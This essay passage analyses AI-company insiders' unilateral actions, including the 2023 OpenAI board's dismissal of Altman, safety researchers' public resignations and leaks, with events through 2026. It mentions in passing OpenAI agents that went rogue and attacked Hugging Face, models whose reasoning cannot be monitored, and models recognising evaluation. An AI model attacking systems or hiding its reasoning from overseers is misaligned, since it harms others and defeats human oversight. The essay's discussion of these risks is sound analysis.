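A trial judge often decides alone and with full authority, but she has to hear both sides and give reasons, and a higher court may reverse her. The curse returns if many judges have the same power and a party can choose among them. Suppose twenty judges each have the authority to suspend a government policy nationwide. Even if suspending it would do more harm than good, a challenger who can find the most receptive judge will usually succeed, just as one of the twenty employees usually published the harmful document.

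A body can keep a decision secret until the announcement and still base it on far more than its members' own impressions. A central bank's rate-setting committee, for example, doesn't ask borrowers for permission and can't tell traders in advance what it will do. But it studies staff forecasts and evidence from businesses, its members argue and vote, and it publishes its reasons. If it makes a mistake, it can change the rate at the next meeting.

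A shareholder who vetoes a merger without consulting anyone acts unilaterally. If she is the only one with a veto, the chance that a good merger is wrongly blocked is just the chance that she misjudges it. If five shareholders each have a veto, the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it is much higher, although each has the same authority she had.

OpenAI's case resembles one in which four members of a six-person board meet without the other two. If the rules allow this, the vote is valid, but the four do not hear what the others know or any objections they might raise. A chief executive should not vote on his own dismissal, but that is no reason to avoid hearing his answer. OpenAI's directors also left out Brockman, their chairman, who did not know what the rest of the board was doing, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Since one of Sutskever's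 memos criticised Brockman too, the directors had some reason to fear that he would tell Altman.

### The argument that a board is already a group

Companies have several directors partly so that each can catch the others' mistakes, and a vote pools their judgements. At OpenAI, dismissing Altman in practice required the votes of all four directors other than him and Brockman, so any of the four could have stopped it by refusing. The unilateralist's curse arises when one mistaken person can cause harm by acting alone, but a mistaken dismissal here required four people to make the same mistake.

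A board created to overrule management also can't seek management's consent. OpenAI's charter reads, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (Fortune, 2023). The company's main investors had no power on the board, according to MacLellan's *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (2023). Less than two months before the dismissal, a journalist asked Toner on stage whether she would really use the board's power to halt work on AGI, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. She avoided the question, but the board had that power so that directors could use it against the company's wishes. Requiring approval from executives, staff or Microsoft would have given those groups a veto that OpenAI's structure had denied them, and the people best able to retaliate would have had the most influence.

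Keeping Altman was also a decision that a few directors made for everyone else. A norm that required wide agreement to dismiss a chief executive, but none to keep one, would favour whoever already ran the company.

Delay also carried risks, because a board that waited to consult widely might have lost its power to decide. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted, argued that if Altman had removed Toner, he would have had a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint allies and control the board permanently. Gwern thought the directors understood this and had been unable to agree on anyone for the vacant seats because of it.

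### What four votes are worth

A vote protects against error only if the voters could make different mistakes. Suppose a harmful dismissal is worth −1 and a beneficial one +1, on the scale used for the five employees. Each of the four directors approves the dismissal if her own estimate of its value is above 0, and all four must approve.

| Errors in the four directors' estimates | They approve a dismissal worth −1 | They approve a dismissal worth +1 |
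| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | under 0.1% | 50.1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 2.1% | 62.7% |
| Identical | 15.9% | 84.1% |

If their errors are independent, the four almost never approve a harmful dismissal, but they also reject half of the beneficial ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, averaging their four estimates is only as accurate as averaging 1.6 independent ones.

OpenAI's directors relied on much of the same evidence, since much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati. But they also had evidence of their own. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* describes some of it, drawing on an investigation by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. By this account, Altman claimed that the company's joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Altman also told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board. McCauley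 hadn't said this, and the directors could check that among themselves without relying on Murati.

They therefore had reasonable grounds to distrust Altman. They knew much less about what would happen if they dismissed him, which depended on people they had not consulted. The staff could leave, Murati could refuse to support the board, and Microsoft could hire anyone who left. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 and depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres, according to an article quoted in the comments on Larks's forum post *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023).

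The value of the dismissal depended on whether it would last. Suppose replacing Altman would be worth +10 if the change lasted and −10 if it collapsed. A director who is 90% sure it will last expects a gain of 8. If the true chance is 20%, the expected result is a loss of 6. Even if she were right about everything Altman had done, she could be badly wrong to dismiss him because she overestimated the chance that the change would last.

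A board set up to overrule management can act without management's permission, but it needs to know whether management can undo its decision. The directors could have consulted staff or executives without seeking their consent, by asking how they would respond to a new chief executive and then going ahead whatever the answer.

### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the affair and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to OpenAI, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers.

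WilmerHale found that OpenAI's board had acted "within its broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman. But it also found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without giving key stakeholders advance notice, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to address its concerns. According to WilmerHale, the board believed that dismissing him would ease internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company.

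The board's original announcement said that the dismissal followed a "deliberative review process". That was partly true in that the directors had spent weeks discussing Altman, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a summary of Toner's podcast interview. But the four of them could have done so without testing their evidence on anyone who might dispute it.

WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means that the directors did not have to dismiss him, not that they were wrong to. It concluded that their announcement accurately stated their reasons, but this does not establish whether Altman had lacked candour. The summary attributes the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's complaint about inaccurate information on safety processes fits this only if she objected to what Altman had told the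 board and not to the products themselves.

The review was not fully independent of its subject. OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers would oversee it, and they chose the firm. Both had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that his conduct required his removal would have made that deal hard to defend. Toner and McCauley pointed out that employees, the press and the public never received the report (Transformer, *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). Taylor told reporters that the review had found that the old board "acted in good faith" (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors*, 2024), but the written summary does not contain those words.

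The findings about haste and secrecy are easier to trust because they match what Toner and Sutskever have said. OpenAI responded to the review with new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. If staff use the hotline, future directors will have more evidence than screenshots from one executive.

### How commentators judged the dismissal

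Ann Skeet, a specialist in leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, thought the board had done what its mission required. In *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, Skeet (2023) argued that a non-profit board has cause to act if it believes the chief executive is failing the mission. But she also thought that Toner should have resigned before publishing a paper about the company, and that OpenAI could not do its work if most of the staff left.

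Sutskever defended the dismissal to employees in similar terms, as the board "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". When an employee asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he agreed that this one was not ideal. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called andrewpei was glad of the dismissal if the directors had acted because Altman was taking the company in an unsafe direction. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that the directors had been right to call Altman out over honesty, and that later evidence supported his own view.

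Mowshowitz argued that if Hagey's reporting was accurate, any responsible board would have voted to remove Altman, and that the lie about McCauley would have been reason enough. But he thought the directors had handled the removal badly, above all by failing to explain themselves in time. He asked the AI model Claude about Hagey's article, and it also called the dismissal justified but poorly executed. A reader replied that such a prompt would get a "yes" whether or not the article supported it.

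Scholars of corporate governance focused on the process. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that the directors might have been right but had undermined their own goals. Evan Epstein, of UC Law San Francisco, was astonished that neither the chairman nor the investors knew. Jason Schloetzer, of Georgetown University, defended the non-profit structure as sensible but thought the pressure to make money from the technology might have been too great for it. Laurie Yoler, an investor who had sat on more than 25 boards, said that companies do better with larger boards whose members have varied experience. Following her advice would also help against the curse if the extra directors had their own evidence.

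Others saw a reckless act by a few people. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, wrote that if this was a safety "coup", the board had "torched $80B of value" (Fortune, 2023). The journalist Kara Swisher called it "a clod of a board". The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* blamed the firing on a belief, supposedly shared by all four directors, that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

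Later evidence weakens the claim of an ideological coup. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, but the directors' testimony and WilmerHale's findings both point to a loss of trust in Altman. The planned share purchase went ahead once Altman was back, so the $80 billion Armstrong cited was not lost. The charge of recklessness is stronger as a criticism of the directors' planning. Within two days of the dismissal, a forum commenter called Fermi–Dirac Distribution wrote that the board seemed unable to think two steps ahead, and noted that Altman might return or start a rival company.

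Even people who accepted the board's authority criticised its refusal to explain itself. Another forum commenter, JWS, thought that OpenAI's charter probably gave the directors the right to act but that they were losing legitimacy by giving no reasons, even inside the company. The commenter titotal wrote that they had "taken a shot without any ammunition", and that boards usually notify partners and argue publicly for big decisions because they have learned to from experience. Pablo and John Halstead, also on the forum, warned against firm verdicts on so little information. By 24 November, Pablo thought new evidence was making the accusation of unprofessional conduct look wrong.

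Scientific American's opinion piece *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* conceded that the execution was "messy" but mostly blamed the rich people who had forced the board to back down. In Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, the journalist Timothy Lee argued that the directors lacked the support of ordinary staff, and that driving researchers out of OpenAI would shift power to companies such as Microsoft and Google that might be less cautious. The later testimony does not support Lee's assumption that the directors were trying to protect humanity from superhuman AI, but his argument about the consequences doesn't depend on their motives.

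Mowshowitz, Lee, Skeet and the governance specialists did not use the term "unilateralist's curse" in their criticisms. Nobody in the forum thread used it either, although effective altruists often discuss the idea. The only mention of unilateral decisions there was in an anonymous Reddit post, where the writer accused Altman himself of making them. Another commenter doubted that the post was genuine.

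Some of the criticism matches the theory. Epstein and titotal objected that the board had shut out people with relevant knowledge, and The Daily Beast's claim about a shared belief implies that the directors' errors were correlated. Swisher thought the directors were clumsy, which is a different complaint, because the curse can affect competent people too. Lee's warning about rival companies concerns the effects of the dismissal, and it would apply even if hundreds of people had approved it.

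### Consulting people without warning Altman

Secret consultation is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, because any one of the people the directors consulted could have told Altman. If each person has a 5% chance of warning him, the chance that he finds out is 23% after five conversations and 64% after twenty. The directors could not have surveyed the staff in secret, but they could have consulted a few well-informed people.

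Murati was the obvious person for the directors to consult before the vote, because she already knew about most of the complaints. According to Mowshowitz, they counted on her support but did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman, even when they asked her to replace him. He thinks they kept their reasons from others largely to protect her as a source, but that can't explain why they didn't tell Murati herself. If they had spoken frankly with her before the vote, they might have learned that she wanted Altman to stay.

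Zilis, who had recently left the board, could have offered evidence that did not come from Murati. When a lawyer asked her at the 2026 trial whether she had raised concerns about Altman internally, she said there had been "a couple of instances", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). However, her ties to Musk would have made her risky to confide in. Outside lawyers were safer because they have a professional duty of confidentiality. They could at least have marked which of the memo's claims were second-hand before anyone took the greater risk of interviewing Altman's close colleagues.

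The directors did not need to tell Microsoft before the vote, but once they had signed their decision, they could have given its chief executive, Satya Nadella, an hour's notice instead of about a minute. By then Altman could not have stopped the vote. "Surprises are bad," Nadella said afterwards, in an interview that Fortune quoted. Notice alone might not have won him over, but it would have let the directors ask what he intended to do.

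Giving Altman a chance to respond was the hardest part. Some of Mowshowitz's readers thought the four should have called a meeting of all six directors and asked Altman why they should not remove him. Others replied that he would have talked one of the four out of it, and losing a single vote would have ended the attempt. If the bylaws allowed it, the directors could have suspended him on full pay first and let lawyers investigate while he prepared his answer. A suspension would have been easier for them to reverse than a dismissal. But he could still have rallied staff and investors from home, and employees might have seen little difference between being suspended and being dismissed.

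A better-prepared board would have had a written explanation ready and a new chief executive who had agreed to serve and knew why Altman was being removed. Without exposing Murati, the directors could have described how they learned of ChatGPT's release, what Altman had not told them about the startup fund, and what Toner had discovered about the safety approvals. They could also have promised employees that the planned share sale would go ahead if investors were still willing. And they could have avoided announcing the decision on a Friday afternoon, which Pozner said had denied staff the time and space to absorb the news.

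Commentators disagree about whether any of this would have been enough. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it, in which case better preparation might have made the dismissal last. Lee thought the company needed the aggressive commercial strategy that Altman represented to pay for its researchers and its next models. If so, the dismissal would have failed anyway, but the directors could have learned this from a few careful conversations before they voted. They might then have tried a smaller step, such as requiring the safety panel to report directly to them.

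## Public resignations

Of the public steps an insider can take, resignation is the least exposed to the unilateralist's curse, because an employee who resigns decides only where she will work, and her employer can carry on without her. The directors who dismissed Altman, by contrast, were choosing a chief executive for the whole company.

Suppose twenty employees each have a 15.9% chance of wrongly concluding that they should leave, the same error rate as in the earlier examples. On average, about three will leave by mistake. The damage from these departures is only proportional to the number of people who are mistaken, whereas one mistaken employee was enough to publish the harmful document. But a public resignation also carries a warning, and a single warning can alarm people without cause, mislead them or reveal a secret. If everyone who leaves issues a warning, at least one mistaken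 warning is almost certain.

A public resignation combines what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation that is getting worse, and voice means trying to change it by complaining. Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. For example, if eight of the twenty people who advise on a release are worried about it and four of those eight resign, the worried share falls from 40% to 25%. He also pointed out that people cannot escape a public harm by leaving the organisation that causes it. A researcher who leaves an AI company still faces the same risk from its models.

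### OpenAI's exit agreements

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike co-led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (NDTV, *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. William Saunders, who had worked on the same problem, told a US Senate committee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance and alignment researcher, left because he no longer trusted the leadership to manage AGI.

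OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing the company or even mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. For Kokotajlo, that equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

The journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public in Vox on 17 May 2024, days after Leike resigned. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had agreed to the terms. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the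 company, unless OpenAI had likewise agreed not to criticize them. The following month, Kokotajlo was one of 13 people who signed the open letter on the right to warn.

The agreements also made quiet departures hard for outsiders to interpret, because a researcher who left without complaint may have been content or protecting most of her savings.

### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February 2026. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. In his letter, he warned that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) described his complaint as being about pressure on the safety team to set aside what matters most. Longer quotations in PC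 Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* show that he had also seen this pressure in himself and in society. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and observed that such resignations often double as advertisements for the person leaving. Sharma had little reason to advertise himself, since he planned to study poetry. The letter revealed no secrets and contained nothing that readers could check.

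The same week, Zoë Hitzig published much more precise objections to advertising at OpenAI. Users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses and relationships, and she feared that selling advertisements based on this "archive of human candor" would give the company a reason to manipulate them. OpenAI had said it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue, but did not respond to questions for Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

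Alex Turner worked at Google DeepMind on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Google made a deal with the Pentagon that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) recounts that before resigning in July, he won the support of more than 250 colleagues for a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. Google replied that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner answered that these commitments were not binding.

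Jacob Coxon reached a far larger audience when he left Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had joined Anthropic only four months earlier because of its reputation for caution, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

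Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they believed no rival would behave as responsibly and so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not be making (quoted in Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). His objection resembles the unilateralist's curse, with the company as the one acting alone. Coxon was not reporting a particular wrong. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors but feared that the race would force it to cut corners.

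An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had "always been transparent" about the risks and built models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, said Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He later added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Some outlets misreported the estimate. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN story, gave it as under 10%, and Financial Express later attributed it to Anthropic as a company.

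Others followed him. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, wrote in mid-September that AI had "the potential to kill us all" and called for companies to coordinate. In October David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left OpenAI after more than three years. He had helped draft its preparedness framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He criticised releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear, and wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning.

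Robinson's complaint was that OpenAI relied too much on fixing problems after they occur. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the month before. But a company can hold back one model and still rely too much on later fixes.

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic in about August and explained why on 26 November. He had joined in October 2024 and risen to lead an internal research infrastructure team. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how a sincere wish to do good can lead a company to race. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to act well, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, even when that means compromising on safety. He cites Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. He also thinks Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI and China has made cooperation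 harder.

His letter also points to information that a departing researcher could reveal. He says that frontier companies closely guard their models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text, and the rate at which those losses are improving. He praises OpenAI for publishing its own. A researcher who published her former employer's figures as she left would be leaking as well as resigning, and the objections to leaking are stronger than those to resigning.

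### What Coxon's resignation changed

Coxon's warning resembled those of Saunders and Sharma, but it drew more than 170 million views and led to interviews on CNN, CBS and Fox News, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. The effect easiest to trace to him is that colleagues who had stayed publicly agreed with him. Besides Hubinger, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He stressed that he was speaking for himself. CNN reported that Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger endorsed it, so a current employee's support helped spread the warning.

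Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a 3,800-word essay calling for companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly. Altman and Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards "the right path forward".

The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, and Amodei said that he agreed with him "much more than" he disagreed, as quoted in Newsbricks' *Anthropic CEO backs AI safety, urges industry to slow down*. But Coxon himself said at Stanford in November that the companies paid "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees would not leave in a "mass exodus". He offered no direct evidence of the executives' motives, but if he is right, each resignation works partly as a threat that others may follow.

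Several other causes were already at work:

- Amodei's essay does not name Coxon. It gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI systems' growing role in building their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) found Coxon's diagnosis repeated in it point by point.
- Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over "recent months", in a passage that Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) translates into Hungarian.
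- Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.
- Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a coordinated slowdown on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned.
- The employees' "Pacing the Frontier" petition had already gone out in July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had since taken steps to pause some training while they investigated what their models had done.

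Amodei would have struggled to form these views and work out a three-step plan in four days, so Coxon probably had more effect on when the executives spoke and how many people listened than on what they thought. The incidents also helped Coxon. In *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Jingnan, 2026), Jingnan pointed to the OpenAI agents that had gone rogue that year as a reason his warning differed from earlier ones. Sharma had led a safety team at the same company, yet his letter in February, before the attack on Hugging Face, drew a good deal of mockery. The comparison is imperfect, because Coxon also wrote more plainly and had senior colleagues to back him up. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #81* that the executives then added to the attention.

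Political results came more slowly. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). President Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as overblown (Asianet Newsable, *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*). The House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess, and according to Understanding AI, no AI law was likely to pass before the new year.

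In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one unilateral step, admitting outside evaluators. By late November, however, the company had delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Zarkesh calls these "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". They are better evidence of a change of course than the September statements, but Coxon's resignation was only one of the pressures on the company.

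### Staying or leaving

"I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving," Coxon said at Stanford, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He thought he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

The effect of a resignation on safety depends largely on the job the person leaves. Coxon had been helping to make models more capable, so by resigning he stopped contributing to the work he feared. Sharma and Robinson worked on safety, and a company that loses such people may become more dangerous. Leike avoided part of this harm by moving to Anthropic and continuing his research there. But people who leave for safety reasons can also speed up the AI race by strengthening a rival. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought they could be more responsible, and Zarkesh now believes the company has significantly accelerated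 AI development.

People who stay keep their access to evidence and may be able to stop a particular release, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. They can sometimes speak in public too. While still employed at Anthropic, Hubinger wrote that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Hubinger and Coxon as responding differently to the same trap, in which nobody believes they can stop alone. Hubinger is senior, and Anthropic tolerated his candour. A junior researcher could not count on the same treatment, especially at OpenAI after that autumn's dismissals.

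The usual argument for staying is that someone less careful would take the job. This may be true, but it can justify staying indefinitely. Hirschman noticed this problem among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. The worse the policy became, the more each could tell himself that he was needed to prevent something worse. Zarkesh sees a similar incentive at Anthropic, where people can justify racing only while they think badly of their competitors. He did not appreciate how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

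People who leave have biases too. Someone who has given up a career has a strong motive to believe leaving was necessary. Zarkesh's doubts grew stronger over three months of talking with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, who may share assumptions of their own. An employee can guard against both biases by deciding in advance what would make her resign, such as the company ignoring a failed safety test, and asking someone outside the company to hold her to it.

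Making a sacrifice to resign is evidence of sincerity but only weak evidence of accuracy. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and pointed out that he could no longer gain by raising the company's value. He kept his OpenAI shares. When the political scientist Robert Reich pressed him about them at Stanford, he called them "blood money" and said that he liked money. Keeping them weakens his claim to the moral high ground more than his claim to honesty, since he would lose money if his warning led investors or regulators to restrain OpenAI.

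Financial Express reports, in general terms, that critics call warnings like his unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. They have a point about his central forecast, because if AI has killed nobody by 2030, Coxon can still say that it could have. But investigators can test other claims that he and Robinson made by asking staff what they privately believe, testing whether models recognise that they are being evaluated, and examining how much time OpenAI allows for safety work before a launch. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The survey shows that the concern is not confined to people who resign, though it does not show that the number is right.

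The same criticism applies to the companies. OpenAI told Robinson's readers that it was making sure its models did not "become more capable than we can safely manage", but nobody can verify that about a model OpenAI has not yet built. Deciding whom to believe about the forecast therefore partly means deciding who should have to prove their case first.

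## Leaks and unapproved contact with outsiders

A researcher who resigns with a warning usually asks the public to take her word for it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the people who signed the June 2024 letter on the right to warn for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The signatories said confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking freely. Leaked documents would supply the details, but leaking is the form of unilateral action most prone to the unilateralist's curse.

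### Why the curse applies so strongly to leaks

One person with access to a document can leak it alone, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Nobody with a duty to the public has to review it first, and an editor who wants the story may not recognise a dangerous technical detail.

An anonymous leaker is less restrained by fear of punishment than other insiders are. Readers also can't ask her how she knows, what she left out or whether she has a grudge. If the company suspects the wrong people, it may punish her colleagues instead.

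Leaks about how a model works can also help rivals copy it. Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". But he too was concerned about setting off an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

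If five rivals read such a story and each has a 20% chance of adopting the technique because of it, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Someone who leaked the design to stop companies from building such models could lead more companies to build them. The identity and motives of The Information's source are not public.

### When a leak may be the only check

The best argument for leaking is that a company may control every approved way of telling outsiders about a safety concern. Having several channels makes the public little safer than having one if the same company can close them all. Managers can hold up an internal report, confidentiality terms still bind staff after they leave, and evaluators work on terms that the company has accepted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individuals who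 assess it and chooses which staff they meet.

But companies do not control regulators, and a confidential report to a regulator avoids most of the damage that a leak can do. A leak is therefore hard to justify unless a regulator has failed to act or clearly cannot. Even a competent regulator may be unable to act if a dangerous decision is legal. Suppose a researcher learns that her company plans to build a model whose reasoning nobody can read. Her managers already know, and no law forbids it. Public pressure may then be the only way to change the decision, and that requires the public to know about the plan.

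Even then, she should disclose the decision but not the method, because the public needs to know that monitoring will get worse, not how engineers built the model. Some risk remains, since news of the decision alone could guide rivals. She should also ask what the company is about to publish. OpenAI issued a system card for Astra, which is a report on the model's abilities and risks, and later cited it as part of its work on monitoring. A leak gives the public little more than an earlier warning if the company will disclose the same fact in its own report, and the case for leaking is much stronger if it won't.

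### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for "allegedly leaking information", according to Transformer, which cites a report in The Information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team and had sent some board members a memo about the danger of Chinese infiltration.

Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Zvi Mowshowitz covered in *OpenAI #8*. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first, and that sharing such safety ideas with outside researchers was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He said he had already received a formal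 warning for sending his security memo to directors, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of warning him again.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised had not led to his departure. She said the company appreciated those concerns but disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

Both sides agree that information went to outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was secret and whether the memo influenced Aschenbrenner's punishment. A rival would not have learned much from the line about timing, since OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it hoped to solve the main problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. But Aschenbrenner decided for himself that the information was safe to share, and a less careful colleague following the same custom might have shared something important.

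### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were safety researchers at OpenAI. Before joining, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Wang was a co-author, as were senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason at length without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He told the Journal he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and had sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him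 to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt for a different reason. OpenAI had let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face and had made Korbak its main technical contact for METR, which hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak said they communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, he complained that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outsiders could not see OpenAI's intellectual property.

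Within weeks of The Information's story, OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

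By their own accounts, the three heard different reasons, and nobody told them in writing what information they had mishandled:

- Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express.
- Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.
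- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, she said, and it had not done so. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share it.

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said their contact with outsiders had taken place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They made three requests:

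1. OpenAI should keep its public promise to embed outside safety auditors, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
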